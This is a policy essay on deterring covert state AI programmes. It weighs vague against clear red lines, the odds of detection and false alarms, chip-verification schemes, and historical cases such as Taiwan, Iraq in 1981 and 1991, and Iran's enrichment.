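A rival that knows how much computing power would trigger an embargo can train a model with slightly less. It can then press for a small exception, or split one training run between two sites. Taking a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a fight, is known as salami tactics. Schelling gives the example of a child whose parents forbid him to go into the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon his parents are telling him not to swim out of sight.

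Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, applies the idea to AI in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. In his example, the United States is ahead and China is trying to hold it back. If American companies slowly add computing power and lengthen their training runs, China may never see a jump large enough to justify intervening.

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, by the political scientist Dan Altman (2015), describes a crisis as a contest between a challenger that tries to take something without fighting and an opponent that draws red lines to prevent it. The challenger gets round those lines with a fait accompli, a gain made so quickly that the opponent must either accept it or escalate. In Altman's data on territorial disputes since 1918, states gained land far more often by seizing it than by frightening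 its owner into giving it up.

This supports the claim that rivals look for ways round a line, but it does not show that governments should make their lines vaguer. Altman also found that two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two states. He argues that challengers are more likely to try to take such places because doing so carries less risk of war. The two-thirds figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all borders are ambiguous, since land grabs might cluster in grey areas partly because there are many of them. Even so, it counts against the view that vagueness stops salami tactics.

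Schelling thought that uncertainty about a government's response could encourage rivals to try small probes, but could also make loopholes less inviting if the government sometimes reacted when it didn't have to. He compared this to placing an occasional booby trap at random. This deterrent requires a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, and no government has yet earned one by punishing a secret AI programme.

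### An uncertain line in numbers

Suppose a rival can develop a capability to any level x between 0 and 1, for a gain of 100x. If x passes a certain line, the government responds, which removes the rival's gain and imposes a further loss of L. If the rival knows the line is 0.6, it stops at 0.6 and gains 60.

Now suppose the rival knows only that the line lies somewhere between 0.2 and 1, with every point equally likely. The average is still 0.6. If the rival goes to x, the chance that it has crossed the line is p = (x − 0.2)/0.8, and on average it gets

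(1 − p) × 100x − p × L

The rival's expected payoff is largest at x = (100 − L)/200, as long as that is at least 0.2. A rival that would lose 60 stops at 0.2, where it runs no risk. One that would lose only 20 goes on to 0.4, accepting a 25 per cent risk of confrontation because its expected payoff there is 25, compared with 20 at 0.2. The result is the same if the rival advances in small steps. Once it has reached 0.4 safely, it knows that the line is above 0.4, but the risk of the next step still outweighs the gain.

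The rival may also suspect that there is no line at all. The last row of the table gives this an even chance.

| What the rival believes about the line | Rival that would lose 60 | Rival that would lose 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It stands at 0.6 | Stops at 0.6, no risk | Stops at 0.6, no risk |
| It lies anywhere from 0.2 to 1 | Stops at 0.2, no risk | Stops at 0.4, 25% risk |
| It stands at 0.2 | Stops at 0.2, no risk | Stops at 0.2, no risk |
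| There may be none; if there is one, it lies anywhere from 0.2 to 1 | Stops at 0.6, 25% risk | Stops at 0.8, 37.5% risk |

A rival stops earlier when the line is uncertain than when it knows the line is at 0.6. It stops well below 0.6 if it has a lot to lose, but if it has little to lose, the uncertain line brings a one in four chance of a confrontation. A clear line at 0.2 would stop both kinds of rival just as early, without that risk, if they believed it. So the case for an uncertain line is strongest when a government cannot make a low line believable, perhaps because everyone knows it would not damage a large trading relationship over a small undeclared site.

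The last row shows that doubt about the government's will can undo the benefit. The rival with 60 to lose goes back up to 0.6, the same level at which the clear line would have stopped it, and now runs a 25 per cent risk. A government that keeps its trigger vague therefore needs the rival to be fairly sure that a trigger exists.

### Do vague lines suit secret AI work?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that imprecise lines can deter a bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM with two others, and Khoja both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They are answering critics who say that MAIM has no clear red lines. They name one trigger, fully automated AI research, but deny that a government has to specify precise lines in advance.

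Their main analogy is with cyberattacks. American generals, they write, have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival seems eager to test the threshold, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. They also point to law, where words such as "reasonable" constrain people without being exactly defined. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile.

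Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague. For example, a rival would learn very little from a threat to sabotage anything called "AGI". They expect governments to start with loose red lines and clarify them in continuing talks. If talks fail, a government could use early, limited sabotage to show the rival that it has gone too far.

Official statements on cyberattacks are vague. In 2014 NATO said it would decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5, its mutual defence clause, in response to a cyberattack. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 left open a nuclear reply to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on infrastructure, without defining "significant". No rival has shut down the American power grid, but these statements may not be the reason, since cutting off a nuclear power's electricity could start a war whatever that country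 had announced.

Rivals have been much bolder about preparing such attacks. In February 2024 American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications operators, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a future conflict. Military Strategy Magazine describes how Moscow in Ukraine and Beijing in the South China Sea similarly used physical means to achieve warlike aims while staying below the Article 5 threshold. Secretly training a frontier model is more like the hackers' preparations than an attack that causes a blackout, so the record on cyberattacks is less encouraging for AI than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest.

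Delaney offers another example. Nobody can say exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. He argues that this uncertainty still deters Russia, because it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that incursions would go unpunished. This is plausible, but the incursions continue. In September 2025 allied forces shot down Russian drones over Poland, and later that month three Russian fighters flew in Estonian airspace for about twelve minutes and left unharmed.

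These flights also differ from a covert AI programme because both sides can learn from them. Radar operators see an intruding jet within minutes, and its pilot soon learns how they have reacted. After enough incidents, each side has a fair idea of what the other tolerates. The word "reasonable" becomes clearer in a similar way, because judges apply it to thousands of cases and publish their reasons. A state that trains models in secret has few such chances to learn. If nobody reacts, it cannot tell whether the other government is tolerating the site or has failed to notice it, and no neutral judge decides whether the training went too far.

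The argument for vague thresholds has some support, because engineers may hand over their research to AI systems task by task, with no obvious moment when it becomes automated. Any exact threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and a rival could plan around it. But the same gradual progress makes it hard for a government with a vague threshold to decide whether the latest progress is enough to justify acting.

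### Taiwan

The United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan from 1955 until the end of 1979, then replaced it with ambiguity about whether it would defend the island. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force a matter "of grave concern" and provides for the sale of defensive arms, but does not promise that Americans would fight. In 1995 Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, then an assistant secretary of defence, what the United States would do in a crisis. He replied that neither side knew, because it would depend on the circumstances.

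Supporters of American ambiguity about defending Taiwan think it discourages China from attacking, because the United States might intervene, and Taiwan from declaring independence, because it could not count on American help if that provoked a war. Those who prefer clarity reply that as China grows stronger, it becomes more likely to gamble that the United States will hesitate. President Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time officials insisted that the policy had not changed.

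Writing in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Seibt suggests that Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" might deter China. Even if Chinese leaders doubt that an American president would choose a war, they might fear that a clash at sea would lead to one. But Seibt considers the strategy precarious because it relies on their calculations and assumptions.

It is hard to measure how much a clear American promise to defend Taiwan would add to deterrence. China has not invaded Taiwan, either while the US defence treaty was in force or since it ended, and for most of that time it lacked the ships to do so. Survey experiments like those Tomz ran on empty threats could show how such a promise changes public opinion in Taiwan or the United States, but not how it changes China's military plans.

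The small island of Quemoy, just off the Chinese coast, provides a little more evidence. President Eisenhower and Dulles deliberately left unclear whether the United States would defend it. They said their response would depend on whether an attack on Quemoy was part of an attack on Taiwan. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy heavily but did not capture it or attack Taiwan. This fits both Altman's finding that states probe where a commitment is vague and Schelling's suggestion that the Chinese or the Russians may have feared a process that nobody could fully control. But Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, had put a large part of his best army on the island, which made the American commitment less ambiguous than Washington wanted.

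### Iraq in 1991 and the commitment trap

American officials have used the phrase "calculated ambiguity" for their refusal to say whether they would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. The usual example is Iraq. In January 1991, days before the Gulf War began, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. He brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush warning Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism against the coalition. Bush had already decided privately not to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might.

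Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the coalition, and calculated ambiguity may well have deterred it. Aziz later said that the reason was fear of nuclear retaliation, but the Iraqi army may also have had practical reasons, since coalition bombing had disrupted its communications and the ground war lasted only four days. The same threat did not stop Iraqi troops from setting fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, which the letter had also forbidden. Perhaps Saddam thought a nuclear response to burning oil wells less likely.

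Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, used the case in *The Commitment Trap* (2000) to argue that such threats are dangerous even when vague, because they make nuclear use more likely if deterrence fails. Suppose an enemy uses chemical weapons after an American president has hinted at a nuclear reply. If the president responds with conventional bombing only, other states may conclude that American hints mean nothing. He may therefore use nuclear weapons to protect the country's reputation, even though he would not have considered it without the threat.

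Sagan's argument implies that ambiguity preserves less freedom than it appears to. Snyder and Borghard, by contrast, found that leaders who had warned of unspecified "grave consequences" could usually explain a retreat afterwards. The two arguments concern partly different audiences, since Snyder and Borghard focus on voters at home and Sagan on future adversaries. Iraq did not really test Sagan's argument, because the chemical attack never came. His concern seems most relevant to AI when a government hints at a far more violent response than it would privately choose. For example, a president who has warned that "all options" are open may be embarrassed to respond to a hidden data centre with a modest tariff.

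### Misreading, and having no policy

An ambiguous statement can deter only if the rival interprets it roughly as the government intended. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea, though he added that obligations to the United Nations would cover such countries. North Korea invaded in June. Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced the decision to invade, but he thought that whoever made that decision had misjudged the American response. That autumn China tried to warn that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. The Americans missed the warning or did not believe it, and advanced towards the Chinese border. According to *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* in Military Strategy Magazine, Schelling later admitted that ambiguity and uncertainty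 can obscure bargaining.

A rival could misread a statement about AI as narrower or more threatening than intended. If Washington warned against a "secret SI programme", Beijing might take the term in its narrower sense and carry on with everything else. Or it might think the United States was preparing to attack its data centres, and hide them better. Altman and Powers (2022) warn in *When Redlines Fail*, written as Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border, that an adversary can simply ignore even a clear red line. They still oppose abandoning red lines altogether.

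Ambiguity can also conceal that a government has no policy. A defence minister who wants to bomb hidden sites and a trade minister who wants to keep selling chips can both sign a statement that "all options remain open", and so put off the argument that a specific commitment would force them to have.

Schelling was more relaxed about ambiguity, because he regarded a commitment as "not so much a policy as a prediction". Governments cannot work out a response to everything in advance. The United States had hardly any formal commitment to India when China attacked in 1962, but Washington sent military aid, and anyone who understood American interests in Asia might have foreseen that. Outsiders have much less evidence for predicting a response to covert AI. They have never seen a government respond to such a programme, and a single country may have strong interests both in responding and in holding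 back. A head of government could at least ask the defence and trade ministries, separately, what they would do in the first week after finding a site. If their answers conflict, the government has not yet decided which interests its ambiguous statement is meant to protect.

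## How do secrecy and uncertain detection change the argument?

A rival that hears a specific threat may hide its programme better instead of giving it up. In the earlier example, a believable commitment raised r, the chance that detection brings a response, to 0.95. With d, the chance of detection, at 0.7, the rival did not build. If it now spends more on secrecy and d falls to 0.6, the product of d and r falls to 0.57, below the 0.625 needed to deter it. Building would then gain the rival 8.8 on average, compared with an average loss of 6.4 before. Even raising r to 1 would not deter it, so the government would have to raise the penalty from 60 to about 76.

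A firm threat also makes secrecy more rewarding. Each percentage point by which the rival lowers d saves it 0.8 on average when r is 0.5, but 1.52 when r is 0.95. But hiding a programme usually slows it down. If secrecy cut the programme's value from 100 to 80, going ahead would be worth only 0.2, even before subtracting the rival's spending on concealment. So a threat that leads a rival to hide its programme may still do some good, but it leaves the government knowing less about that programme.

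### Striking without proof

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that can shift the balance of power by investing in arms, and opponents that can attack to stop them. If the opponent can see the investment, peace prevails, because the state knows that arming would bring a preventive attack. If the investment may go undetected, the state has a reason to arm in secret until it is too late to stop. The opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

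Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival's covert programme succeeded. A strike would be certain to end any such programme, but the government would lose 30 by striking, whether or not the programme existed. It does better to strike if it thinks the chance of a programme is above 30 per cent. If it fears a decisive strategic advantage and puts the loss from the programme at 1,000, the threshold falls to 3 per cent. The loss from striking a nuclear-armed rival might be far greater than 30. If it were greater than the loss from the programme itself, the government would never want to strike, and a threat to do so would not be credible.

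If the government never struck without proof, the rival could build in secret with little risk, but if the rival never built, the government would have no reason to strike. Some chance therefore remains both that the rival has a hidden programme and that the government will attack a rival that has none.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how such a contest develops over time. One state works on nuclear weapons while another observes its progress imperfectly, and the two have no agreement to prevent proliferation. The observer waits and attacks only when the programme seems about to succeed. Because it can misjudge the moment, some programmes succeed by surprise and some preventive wars are "mistaken". Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that the observer must also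 expect the bargaining power it would lose by waiting to outweigh its losses from a war.

Bas and Coe also looked at 219 historical cases. According to Chicago Policy Review, the likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6 per cent when observers thought a programme was less than four years from success, and 1.9 per cent when they thought it was further away. This fits the model, but 6 per cent of 219 would be only 13 attacks, so the comparison depends on very few events. Most programmes that seemed close to success were not attacked.

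In this model, better monitoring can encourage proliferation. An observer that sees how little progress a programme has made may relax, giving the rival a chance to finish it. Waiting would be riskier with AI, because a training run at a completed site may last only weeks or months. A government that planned to act at the last moment might fail to recognise it.

### Hiding weakness

A state may also refuse inspections because they would reveal that it has no advanced weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have acquired such weapons. Leaders who are doves would never attack, and hawks always would. Opportunists would attack if they knew the small power was unarmed, but not if they thought it was armed. Uncertainty about whether the small power is armed protects it from opportunists.

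Suppose an opportunist would gain 20 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 40 by attacking an armed one. He will stay away if he thinks the chance that the state is armed is above one in three. A small power can therefore get some of the protection of weapons without paying for them, as Saddam Hussein apparently hoped to do when he refused to dispel suspicions about Iraq. If inspectors could reveal everything, the small power would have a stronger reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström found that ambiguity can sometimes leave both countries better off, and that tough demands for inspections always increase the risk of proliferation.

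This result depends on three conditions. Weapons must be cheap enough that the small power would want them even under full inspection. Otherwise it would stay unarmed when inspected, and the big power would gain nothing from ambiguity. The big power must also fear weapons in the hands of a reckless leader, who might share them with terrorists. Without that fear, an armed state would always do better to reveal its weapons, so a state that revealed nothing would look unarmed. Finally, there must be some chance that the small power invests in weapons, because an opportunist who was sure it never did would attack.

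A country that is behind in AI might have a similar reason to keep inspectors away from its data centres. An accurate count of its chips would show its rivals how far behind it was and weaken its position in trade talks. If those rivals have promised to punish secret programmes, it must either reveal its weakness or risk punishment for a programme it does not have. The comparison is loose because the model concerns states that would be attacked for being unarmed, and a country is much less likely to be attacked for lacking frontier AI.

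### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Governments can also be wrong about who is responsible. In 1998 the US Defense Department traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi and suspected Iraq. The United States sent a strike team there, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use this case to illustrate misidentification. Their model also includes false alarms, in which a government perceives an attack that never happened, and failures to detect real attacks. The government wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others, who then have less to fear and attack more. Similarly, a government preoccupied with China might blame it for an AI training run that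 another customer carried out in a rented data centre in a third country.

In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks can weaken it. In one example, Iran learns to notice every Israeli attack but mistakes some of them for Saudi ones. It therefore stops trusting the signs of a Saudi attack and no longer responds to them, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. The signs of an Israeli attack then become less reliable too, because more of them come from Saudi attacks. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

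Better evidence can weaken deterrence even when there is only one possible attacker. Suppose the United States retaliates against some attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, although a few may be false alarms. It then discovers that only North Korean hackers use a certain piece of code, which it can sometimes find after an attack. When it doesn't find the code, it becomes less sure that North Korea was responsible and retaliates less often, so the probability of an attack in this example rises from one in four to one in three. The same could happen with AI if a government recruited an informant who could occasionally confirm a covert training run. If the informant reported nothing, officials might take satellite pictures of a new site less seriously than before.

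A government can reduce this problem by committing itself in advance. Baliga and colleagues found that the best commitment makes every attacker attack less often, but does not always require more retaliation after weak evidence. In another example, a government without a commitment retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is moderate or strong. With the best commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence. The commitment deters so many attacks that moderate evidence is more likely than before to be a false alarm. Their 2019 paper, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it is not.

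A mild response can also weaken deterrence, because the government may be tempted to use it when the evidence is uncertain. In the model, adding a more destructive response always strengthens deterrence. But the model assumes that the government benefits from retaliating against the guilty party, and it leaves out any escalation afterwards. The model therefore supports promising a firm response to clear evidence of a covert AI programme, but it cannot show that bombing the site would be wise.

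### False alarms and automatic responses

Suppose analysts suspect 1,000 sites of hiding frontier AI programmes, and 100 of them do. A warning sign, such as an unexplained power line to a closed compound, appears at 80 per cent of those 100 sites and 10 per cent of the other 900. The analysts therefore see the sign at 170 sites, 80 with a hidden programme and 90 without. Only 47 per cent of the sites with the sign have a hidden programme, even though the sign is eight times as common at sites that have one.

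A government that responded automatically to this sign would punish more innocent sites than guilty ones. It could wait for a second sign, such as an unusual purchase of cooling equipment. The table assumes that the second sign is as reliable as the first and that the two appear independently within each group of sites. The last two columns are for the original rival, which would gain 100 from a successful programme and lose 60 from a response.

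| When the government responds | Real sites hit, out of 100 | Innocent sites hit, out of 900 | Share of responses that are right | Rival's average result with a covert programme | Its average result with an innocent site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When either sign appears | 96 | 171 | 36% | −53.6 | −11.4 |
| When the first sign appears | 80 | 90 | 47% | −28 | −6 |
| When both signs appear | 64 | 9 | 88% | −2.4 | −0.6 |

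A government that waits for both signs avoids nine-tenths of the mistakes it would make by acting on one, but it misses more than a third of the real programmes. The rival is then only 1.8 worse off with a covert programme than with an innocent site, so a little more secrecy would make the covert programme worthwhile.

In practice the two signs would probably not be independent. A large commercial data centre needs both electricity and cooling, so an innocent site that shows one sign is likely to show the other. If the signs always appeared together, the second would add no information, and a warning would still be right only 47 per cent of the time.

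The 10 per cent is also a guess. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, writes that the most important judgements in international politics also tend to be the most subjective. If 2 per cent of suspected sites were real, a warning would be right 14 per cent of the time, and if 30 per cent were real, 77 per cent of the time. Successful deterrence would also make warnings less reliable. If 10 per cent of sites were real at first, and a threat persuaded half the states with real programmes to abandon them but keep the sites for ordinary work, warnings would then be right only 30 per cent of the time.

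At 47 per cent, responding to every warning makes sense only if a correct response does somewhat more good than a mistaken one does harm. That might be true of suspending chip sales, since a government can apologise and resume them. It is much less likely to be true of an air strike. Yet by the earlier calculation, a government that puts its possible loss at 1,000 and the harm from a strike at 30 would bomb all 1,000 suspected sites before looking for any warning sign. A government that reaches this conclusion should check both estimates before acting.

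An automatic rule could instead require officials to ask the rival for an explanation after the first sign, and to impose penalties only after stronger evidence. This would let an innocent state clear itself, but the delay would also give a guilty state time to finish its programme.

### What outsiders can see

Electricity use, chip deliveries and satellite images can give a rough idea of how much computing a site could do. They reveal much less about what the computing is for, because the same building could train a frontier model or run a chatbot for millions of customers. To tell the difference, a government usually needs someone inside the project, intercepted messages or access to the site's records.

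In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold argues that uncertain detection is a serious weakness in MAIM's threats of sabotage. Governments that count chips and data centres may miss better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient ways of learning from data. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because it had cost much less than American frontier models. Governments could also see a race to superintelligence where there is none. Washington might, for example, draw that conclusion from China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service.

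The DeepSeek case shows that outsiders can misjudge a company's progress, but it is weak evidence of how well a state could hide a programme, since DeepSeek released its model publicly. Arnold recommends tracking algorithms, talent and energy as well as chips. That would give analysts more evidence, though some of it could be misleading.

He also worries that AI development may be spread across too many laboratories and sites to follow. He thinks China currently finds it easier to monitor the United States than the other way round, because security at American companies is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. But leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly, which gives outsiders some insight into their work. Espionage could raise tensions, since spies who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A rival may also spread false information to make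 its programme look less advanced.

Speed is probably the most serious of Arnold's concerns for a government that relies on sabotage. He refers to a "fast takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable within minutes, hours or days, too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to decide what to do. A government that relied on sanctions would have less need to act before the training run ended, although sanctions wouldn't take away what the rival had gained.

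Whether a secret project is found before it finishes depends partly on how long the work takes. Suppose analysts have the same chance of finding a site each month, about 9.5 per cent, which gives them a 70 per cent chance of finding it within a year. They would have a 45 per cent chance of finding a six-month project before it finished, and a 26 per cent chance of finding a three-month one. In practice the monthly chance would vary, because builders and delivery lorries make a site easier to notice during construction than during a training run. Software can stay hidden even while it is doing damage. The Stuxnet computer worm disrupted Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people.

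### Verification

Governments could agree to make their AI work easier to check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to AI chips to verify claims about how the chips had been used. An international body would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for unregistered sites and attempts to get round the system, much as they look for illicit nuclear work.

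Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and test them thoroughly. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. With 5,000 chips the chance would be over 99 per cent, but with 100 it would be less than 10 per cent. Random testing is therefore much more likely to catch tampering on the scale needed for frontier training than tampering for a small project. In either case, inspectors would have to recognise a compromised chip when they tested it.

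A register could improve deterrence without uncovering more covert sites. Suppose it helped analysts explain most innocent sites, so that the warning sign in the earlier example raised suspicion at only 2 per cent of them instead of 10. A warning would then be right 82 per cent of the time. This kind of improvement always helps in Baliga and colleagues' model.

Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could be scaled up relatively quickly, but governments would first have to trust its design. Each might suspect the other of putting a hidden weakness in the security processor. One solution is to pass everything through two processors, one made by each side, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. Older AI chips without these processors would also have to be registered. Until such a system exists, a government that wants to publish a threat would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence.

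### Smaller programmes and secret use

If engineers can get more from each chip, a state can train a dangerous model at a smaller site that is harder to distinguish from ordinary computing. It might also divide the work among several sites, which could make each one less conspicuous but gives analysts more places to find. If each of four sites has an independent 26 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 70 per cent. But finding one may not be enough if it looks like a normal data centre and nobody recognises its connection with the others.

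Aarne and Petrie expect that some people could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power. They think governments could probably still control the most powerful models, since those need far more. That is reasonable while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but less reassuring as smaller systems improve.

Secret military use of an existing model is a harder problem. Aarne and Petrie note that a state would need to compromise many chips to get round rules on training, but could break rules on using or adapting a model with only a few. Suppose d, the chance of detecting such use, is 0.1. Even if r is 0.95, the penalty would have to exceed 950 to deter a state that expects to gain 100. A threat of this size would be hard to believe, particularly if the offence were connecting a publicly available model to an army's planning software.

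The government might learn of secret use from a defector, captured equipment or the way the rival's forces behave in battle, possibly long after the system went into service. A public threat could still discourage officers who fear that a colleague will talk, but the government would be unwise to assume that there are no violations because it has heard of none.

### After detection

Even certain detection would not deter a rival that expected no serious consequences. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this argument about arms control in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation study, and developed it in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's warning that a violator may think it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

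Iklé distinguished measures that restore the previous military balance from those that punish the violator. If the injured country only restores the balance, the violator may have little to lose by cheating. In the deterrence calculation, L, the penalty beyond the failure of the programme, is then zero. The rival would go ahead unless it was certain that the government would find the programme and respond. A government that only promised to speed up its own AI research after finding a hidden site would have this problem.

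Punishment is more likely to deter, but it also burdens the country that imposes it. Iklé thought the injured country had to be willing to spend more on defence and risk greater military competition. He doubted that world opinion would hurt a violator much, because people forget quickly. He also expected economic and political sanctions to work better against cautious states than adventurous ones, and thought them unlikely to be enough without military measures. Leaders might decide that other policies mattered more than punishing an act they could no longer undo. An American president who discovered a covert Chinese AI programme during trade talks could easily put the talks first.

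Iklé was writing about broken agreements, but China and the United States have no agreement that prohibits secret frontier training. A government accusing its rival of such a programme would therefore have to persuade others that the programme was wrong as well as that it existed. Roberts adds that countries which do not feel threatened by a violation may see little reason to help punish it. Chip-producing countries might see little reason to help punish secret training abroad if an embargo would hurt their own companies.

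The evidence must also convince people outside the intelligence services. Iklé wanted the public to see it as authoritative and impartial. Roberts found in 2001 that many American allies considered the United States unreliable in uncovering and sharing evidence of violations, partly because earlier accusations had failed to persuade them. He notes that allies may also find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishment. A satellite picture of a data centre would be particularly easy to dispute, because the rival could say, perhaps truthfully, that the centre was for commercial use.

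The standard of proof should depend on the response. A government can reasonably ask a rival for an explanation when its analysts are 47 per cent sure. It should be much surer before it imposes long sanctions, and surer still before it attacks a site where people work. If it announces these standards in advance, allies will know what to expect, but the rival will also know how much doubt it needs to create.

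The most convincing evidence may be the most damaging to reveal. If a government publishes an intercepted message, the rival can change its communications. If it quotes a document that only ten people have seen, it may endanger the person who supplied it. Suppose revealing a source reduces d from 0.7 to 0.5 for the rival's next programme. Even with r at 0.95, their product would fall to 0.475, and the government would have to raise the penalty from 60 to more than 110 to deter the rival again.

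A government could show the evidence only to close allies, or look for commercial satellite images that support the same conclusion. It could also confront the rival in private and name the site without revealing how it found out. But the rival may deny everything, and other governments would have only the accusing government's word for what was inside. A government that still decided to protect its source might have to choose a response it could carry out alone, such as tightening its own export controls.

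## What happened when governments faced hidden weapons programmes?

Israel, the United States and Britain have all discovered, or thought they had discovered, another state's hidden weapons programme. Some of their leaders had announced a policy beforehand, and some protested in private. Israel bombed a reactor in 2007 and did not admit it for more than ten years. The US Congress tried to limit presidents' choices by making sanctions automatic.

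### Iraq's reactor in 1981

French companies were building Iraq's reactor openly at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and Iraq had accepted international inspections. Israel thought Saddam Hussein was hiding a plan to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Israel had published no general policy on such reactors. It had privately asked France to stop the project, and many historians blame Israeli agents for a 1979 explosion that damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse.

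Israeli jets destroyed the reactor on Sunday 7 June 1981. Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards might have spread radioactive material; no new discovery prompted the attack. The government then issued a statement, which appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*. The government had picked a Sunday because it expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts at the site to be off that day. It claimed that no foreign expert was harmed, but the raid had killed a French engineer.

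The statement also promised that "under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction". This became known as the Begin doctrine, after Prime Minister Menachem Begin, though *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, calls it unofficial. Begin sounded certain that Israel would respond, but he did not say how, or how far an enemy's weapons programme would have to get first.

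The UN Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States held back some fighter jets for a few months. Iraq moved its nuclear work to secret sites and tried to enrich uranium instead. Western intelligence agencies did not discover most of this until after the 1991 Gulf War. Defenders of the raid point out that Saddam had no bomb in 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack had set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route.

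According to INSS, Israel's enemies learned from its strikes on reactors and built targets that are harder to attack. In the earlier calculation, the doctrine raised r (the chance of a response), and Israel's enemies tried to lower d (the chance of detection) and L (the damage a response could do). The doctrine did not deter Syria, Libya or Iran from working on nuclear weapons after 1981, and nobody can say whether it deterred anyone else.

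### Netanyahu's line on enrichment

Iran had hidden two enrichment plants. Dissidents exposed the one at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders revealed the other, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. By 2012 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were visiting both. Iran said its programme was civilian, but it might still have been hiding a plan to build a bomb or a workshop for assembling one.

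Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs about 90, but a country that has reached 20 per cent has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. On 27 September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action* reported that he placed the line before the end of the second stage, medium enrichment, which he expected Iran to finish by the following summer at the latest. Reuters' *Netanyahu draws "red line" on Iran's nuclear program* (2012) noted that the United States had refused to set an ultimatum, so Netanyahu was addressing Washington as well as Tehran. He argued that such lines prevent wars, according to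 DW's *Israel draws Iranian red line* (2012).

He chose enrichment because inspectors could measure it. Dore Gold, a former Israeli diplomat, explained that no intelligence agency could be sure of noticing in time that Iran was assembling a warhead. BICOM, a British research group on Israel, estimated that one bomb would take about 225 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which further enrichment would turn into 25 kg of bomb material. Iran then had just over 90 kg of the 20 per cent uranium. The IAEA regularly published the size of this stockpile, so Iran knew it was roughly 135 kg short of the amount for one bomb.

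President Obama drew a different line, that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon. Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu treated having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as essentially the same as having one. Obama's line left more time for diplomacy, but Iran could have crossed it in a small hidden workshop.

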